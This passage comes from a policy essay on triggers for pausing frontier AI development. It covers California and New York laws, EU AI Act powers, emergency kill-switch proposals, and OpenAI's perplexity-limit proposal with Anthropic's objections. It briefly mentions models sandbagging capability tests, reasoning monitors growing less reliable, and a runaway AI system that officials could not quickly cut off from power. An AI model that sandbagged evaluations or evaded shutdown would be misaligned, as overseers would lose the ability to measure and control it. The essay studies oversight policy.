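Evidence from past trips is even scarcer for capability thresholds. The US nuclear regulator counts each plant's unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, so it can identify plants that trip too often. Clapham could study thousands of interruptions because European exchanges stop trading in single securities all the time. By contrast, the American market-wide breaker stopped trading on only five days between its introduction and the end of 2020, and experts still disagree about whether the halts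 helped. Capability thresholds have also produced very few cases, including OpenAI's partial pause for Astra, and a developer might add only a handful a year. Monitors that interrupt individual tasks could produce enough alerts to estimate how often those alerts are wrong, but that figure would reveal little about the errors of a capability test.

Rehearsals can make up for part of this lack of experience. The companies that process US market data test the breaker four times a year, and each exchange must take part in at least two. After the March 2020 halts, the MWCB Working Group also wanted important trading firms to confirm each year that they could receive a halt message and resume trading normally. AI developers could practise a pause in the same way, with a made-up evaluation result and a real order to stop. This would show whether the stop works and how long it takes, but not whether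 the threshold is set correctly.

The comparison is weakest when a developer would have to stop alone. When the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, trading stops on every US stock and options exchange, so nobody can sell the same shares elsewhere. If one exchange halts even slightly later than the others, trading continues there. In March 2020 the Chicago futures exchange halted trading by hand about a minute after the stock exchanges, and traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in between. Sifat and Mohamad note that some researchers want exchanges in different countries to coordinate their halts too, so that orders do not move from one to another. A developer that pauses under its own policy is like a single exchange that closes while its competitors stay open.

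## Laws and joint limits that would bind every developer

A government could in principle stop every AI developer under its jurisdiction at once, just as a regulator can close every exchange. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone would then be much weaker, because no domestic rival could use the pause to catch up. This suggests the stronger claim that a trigger can bind one developer only if it also binds the others.

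The claim is wrong about orders from outside a company. Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 after the US government's order in June 2026, before OpenAI's Sol faced similar restrictions. The claim fits voluntary promises better, since a company can withdraw a promise when its rivals make no similar one. A law could stop companies from withdrawing such promises, but existing laws do this only in part.

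### Duties to publish and duties to stop

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it defines and tests its capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies in response, and how it reviews the results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. SB 53 sets no capability thresholds and does not require a developer to stop when a model reaches one.

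The law does require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A developer that ignores a duty to halt in its own framework breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A pause could easily cost a hundred times as much, so the fine alone would deter few companies. A developer can also remove the duty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even discourage companies from making firm promises, since they can be fined for breaking them.

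New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, went further by prohibiting the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that dropped this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

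The European Union comes closest to imposing a duty to stop. Its AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do. They may develop, sell or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first make the risks acceptable, for instance by adding safeguards or by withholding, restricting or recalling the model.

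This is a real commitment to stop, but each company defines its own risk tiers and judges the risk itself. Meta refused to sign the code when it opened for signature in 2025.

The AI Act also gives the European Commission powers that don't depend on the code. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, and if it finds serious grounds for concern, it can tell the company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how the Commission will use them.

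### Emergency shutdown powers

American proposals of 2026 focus on stopping a model in an emergency. In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend shutoff mechanisms for frontier models (Mills, 2026, *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline*). The agencies also had to propose ways to place independent verifiers inside AI labs. The order revived parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

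Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for all AI developers. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their own successors without human input.

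The power to cap self-improvement could matter more for capability evaluations than the power to shut models down. A cap could apply before anything had gone wrong, based on what a model can do. A shutdown order requires an emergency, and a locked model with alarming test scores may not count as one.

Members of Congress have made similar proposals. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* describes the outline of the SAFE AI Act that three House members released on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and let the government stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". An updated FRONTIER Act would create an Office of AI Security, penalise near misses and guarantee independent verifiers access inside the labs. Other bills would require kill switches for harmful incidents, and Ji and colleagues note that some proposals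 would let officials order their use.

| Law or proposal | What could lead to a stop | Who decides | How a developer could contest it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A halt clause in the developer's own framework | The developer; the attorney general can sue over a breach | In court | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A halt clause in the developer's own framework | The developer; the attorney general can sue over a breach | In court | Applies from January 2027 |
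| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer's judgment that a risk is unacceptable, or serious concern after a Commission evaluation | The developer or the Commission | In the EU's courts | In force |
| California's recommendations | An emergency | The state | Legislation would have to settle this | No law yet |
| SAFE AI Act | A serious and immediate danger | The federal government | The full bill would have to settle this | Outline only |
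| Federal kill-switch bills | A harmful incident in progress | Government officials, under some proposals | One bill in Congress gives officials five days to answer a company's petition | Not law |

None of these measures requires shutdown, rollback or deletion on the basis of an evaluation result alone. The European rules come closest, but someone must still judge whether the risk is acceptable or the concern is serious.

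The California proposal has the clearest path to becoming law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Legislators would still have to define what counts as an emergency.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

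Developers could also bind one another by agreement, without a law. *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published with OpenAI on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains OpenAI's argument that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. If several labs followed the same rules, each would know what its rivals had to do.

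The suggested metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of −ln *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

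Since GPT-3.5, OpenAI has measured its models on internal code kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 (a perplexity of 2.7), according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1).

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a week before Altman and Brockman's proposal. He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, where perplexity is about 2. He does not know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them. He wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to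 monitoring models' written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable.

Unlike a dangerous-capability threshold, a limit on loss could stop a model with a dangerous ability that no one had thought to test for. Developers could also predict when a model would reach the limit, because loss falls gradually during training and researchers can forecast it. But a low loss shows only that a model predicts text well, so the limit could stop a model that turned out to be harmless. The error would then be in where the limit was set, not in the measurement.

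The proposal also leaves out the parts that would make it binding. It doesn't specify the first limit or the monitoring test a developer must pass, and The Rupture Brief notes that it names no outside verifier. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh for a first draft, but a company could endorse the proposal today without changing its plans.

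### Kaplan's objections to perplexity

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's own loss figures. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists drawbacks that a full system of limits would have to overcome.

Loss doesn't reflect much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, but before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. The Rupture Brief reports that, by Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals. On Anthropic's internal index of ability, however, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5.

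The measure is also easy to game, partly because each lab tests its models on its own code. Code that follows regular patterns is easier to predict, so a lab could stay within a limit by choosing a less regular sample.

Even honest labs could get different scores for equally good predictions. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one model divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so a limit of 0.8 would stop only the second.

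Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, rather than tokens, would remove this difference. The labs would also need to use the same test text, which an outside body would have to keep secret so that it did not end up in anyone's training data.

Kaplan also worries that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among models with the same perplexity, ability rose about 52 percent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap would at most roughly halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it is, especially once a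 cap gives developers a reason to look for other ways to improve.

Pachocki anticipated part of this problem, since he wanted limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". But those would presumably include tests of finished models, so the problems of ambiguous results and sandbagging would return. Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators in the labs, which would make both kinds of measurement easier to trust. A lab could still leave a voluntary agreement when the limit began to harm its interests, and competitors who agreed to hold back their products could face antitrust problems that a law would avoid.

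### Amodei's principles for legislation

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to impose limits. On the day OpenAI published its proposal, he outlined a law that would include risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and rules to pace the most capable models.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes a proposal that would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could then block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but it would have to follow a well-defined administrative process so that officials could not make arbitrary or secret decisions.

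Amodei also proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build its successors. This automatic pause is unusual because it would apply to every such model, whatever its test results. Testers would have the same time to examine each model, and a company could not shorten the wait by scoring better. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version on its own.

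The federal rules would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with them should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

Amodei's outline would solve much of the problem Anthropic described when it dropped its own pause rule, because American competitors would face the same regulator. The outline sets no score at which the government must act, so evaluation results would serve as advice. But the adviser and the decision-maker would both be outside the company, a large change from the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI.

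### Would American rules be enough?

Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, support most of Amodei's principles but think domestic rules cannot make the risk very small. They think this would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. Amodei rejects a general pause and puts more weight on keeping authoritarian states from building advanced AI first.

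The AI Futures Project estimates that the 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run, during which other research continues, will delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this figure is slightly too low. These are median results from a model with wide uncertainty, and they don't account for any improvement in safeguards that the extra time makes possible.

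The size of these figures still suggests that a trigger halting one model's training may delay a developer's progress by much less than the length of the halt. The developer can stop its most visible work while continuing the research that leads to the next model.

Lifland's group also disagrees with Amodei about what to regulate. It would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block a model at a capability threshold until its safeguards improve. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, in which a company would have to use perhaps 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety work that it publishes. Auditors would check how the company used its computers, which is simpler than judging whether a model is dangerous. Measurements of models' abilities would help the government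 adjust the percentages, but no single result would trigger a halt.

Lifland and colleagues think the ideal rule would eventually limit risk itself, for example to less than a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month, with independent assessors enforcing it. A company that stayed exactly at that limit for a year would create a total risk of about 11 percent, so the limit would need to be far lower for most people to tolerate it. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimates are subjective, which makes such a rule more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

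### From a test result to an official decision

Governments have begun to test models and to seek emergency powers over them, but critics say nobody has linked the test results to the powers. Bureau of AI notes that "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger" are standards of judgment rather than measurements, and that the summaries of the proposals do not specify what evidence would meet them. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when this would be justified.

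The criticism is too strong for Europe, where the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model and act on the results. It is largely fair elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra but had no legal power to delay its release. The American order against Fable 5 did stop a model, but it was not based on a published rule about what should follow from a test result.

Suppose an independent tester in California finds that a model in training can plan and carry out attacks on well-protected power grids. The November recommendations would give the state the tester and the power to order a shutdown, but an official would still have to decide whether an ability nobody had yet used was an emergency. Waiting for an attack would make the test of little use, but if the official acted at once, the company could reasonably object that nothing had happened.

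This second possibility worries some opponents of the new powers. Frazier's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) warns that fear of catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke such powers before any emergency occurs. An evaluation result would tempt them to do so because it concerns future harm.

Amodei's outline avoids much of this difficulty because the power to block a model would not depend on an emergency. Officials could act on a test result through an ordinary procedure, giving the company reasons and a chance to reply, and keep emergency orders for incidents in progress. The procedure might take weeks, so a law would need to specify whether the company must pause in the meantime. Lifland expects disputes over such decisions whatever the procedure, because no one can assess the risks well, but he still prefers them to leaving the decision with the companies.

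The other proposals supply some of the missing parts. California has already passed laws to create independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors, according to Bureau of AI. The FRONTIER Act's guaranteed access would also help, because a reviewer who sees only what the company selects cannot tell an official much. None of the American proposals yet sets out which results a tester must report, to whom and how quickly, and what the official must do next.

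### Foreign developers, published weights and verification

A government can most easily enforce a stop on a company that has staff, computers or customers in its territory. The EU can threaten a foreign developer with fines and the loss of European customers, but a developer that cares little about that market can leave it. American law has even less power over a Chinese laboratory that trains its models in China. Some foreign developers are willing to make promises, as China's Zhipu.ai did when it signed the voluntary Seoul commitments in 2024, but nobody could enforce those promises.

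Domestic rules might slow foreign developers indirectly. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models and could steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would leave them less to copy. This would weaken the objection that foreign rivals would overtake a country that holds back, but would not remove it, because Chinese companies also do their own research. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He welcomes a hotline between the two governments for reporting incidents, though this falls far short of a shared limit.

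Once a model's weights are public, a shutdown order to its developer comes too late to stop others from running it. Officials could order any hosting companies they can find to stop offering the model.

Officials may be unable to stop an AI system even if they know where it is running. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that American officials could not stop a runaway system both quickly and lawfully by cutting its electricity. If the company did not cooperate, they would realistically have to go to court. Backup generators could also keep the computers running, as on-site power did in two recent events when data centres lost their grid connection. The paper criticises current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

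A complete halt to improving models is easier to verify than a limit on what models can do. To enforce a limit, inspectors must run reliable tests on unreleased models and make sure that the company has not hidden a better one. Under a halt, they can check that every computer is either idle or serving customers. Lifland and colleagues suggest a halt as a stopgap because a government could enforce it with little preparation. But it would be the most expensive rule for the companies and would block improvements to harmless models as well as dangerous ones.

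This trade-off is harsher between rival countries. Inspectors with an employee's access could check a detailed limit, but a government that fears espionage is unlikely to give another country's inspectors that access. It might let them count chips and measure electricity use, which could reveal a large training run but not what the resulting model can do. An international agreement would therefore probably have to begin with limits on computing power, even if its purpose was to prevent particular dangerous abilities.
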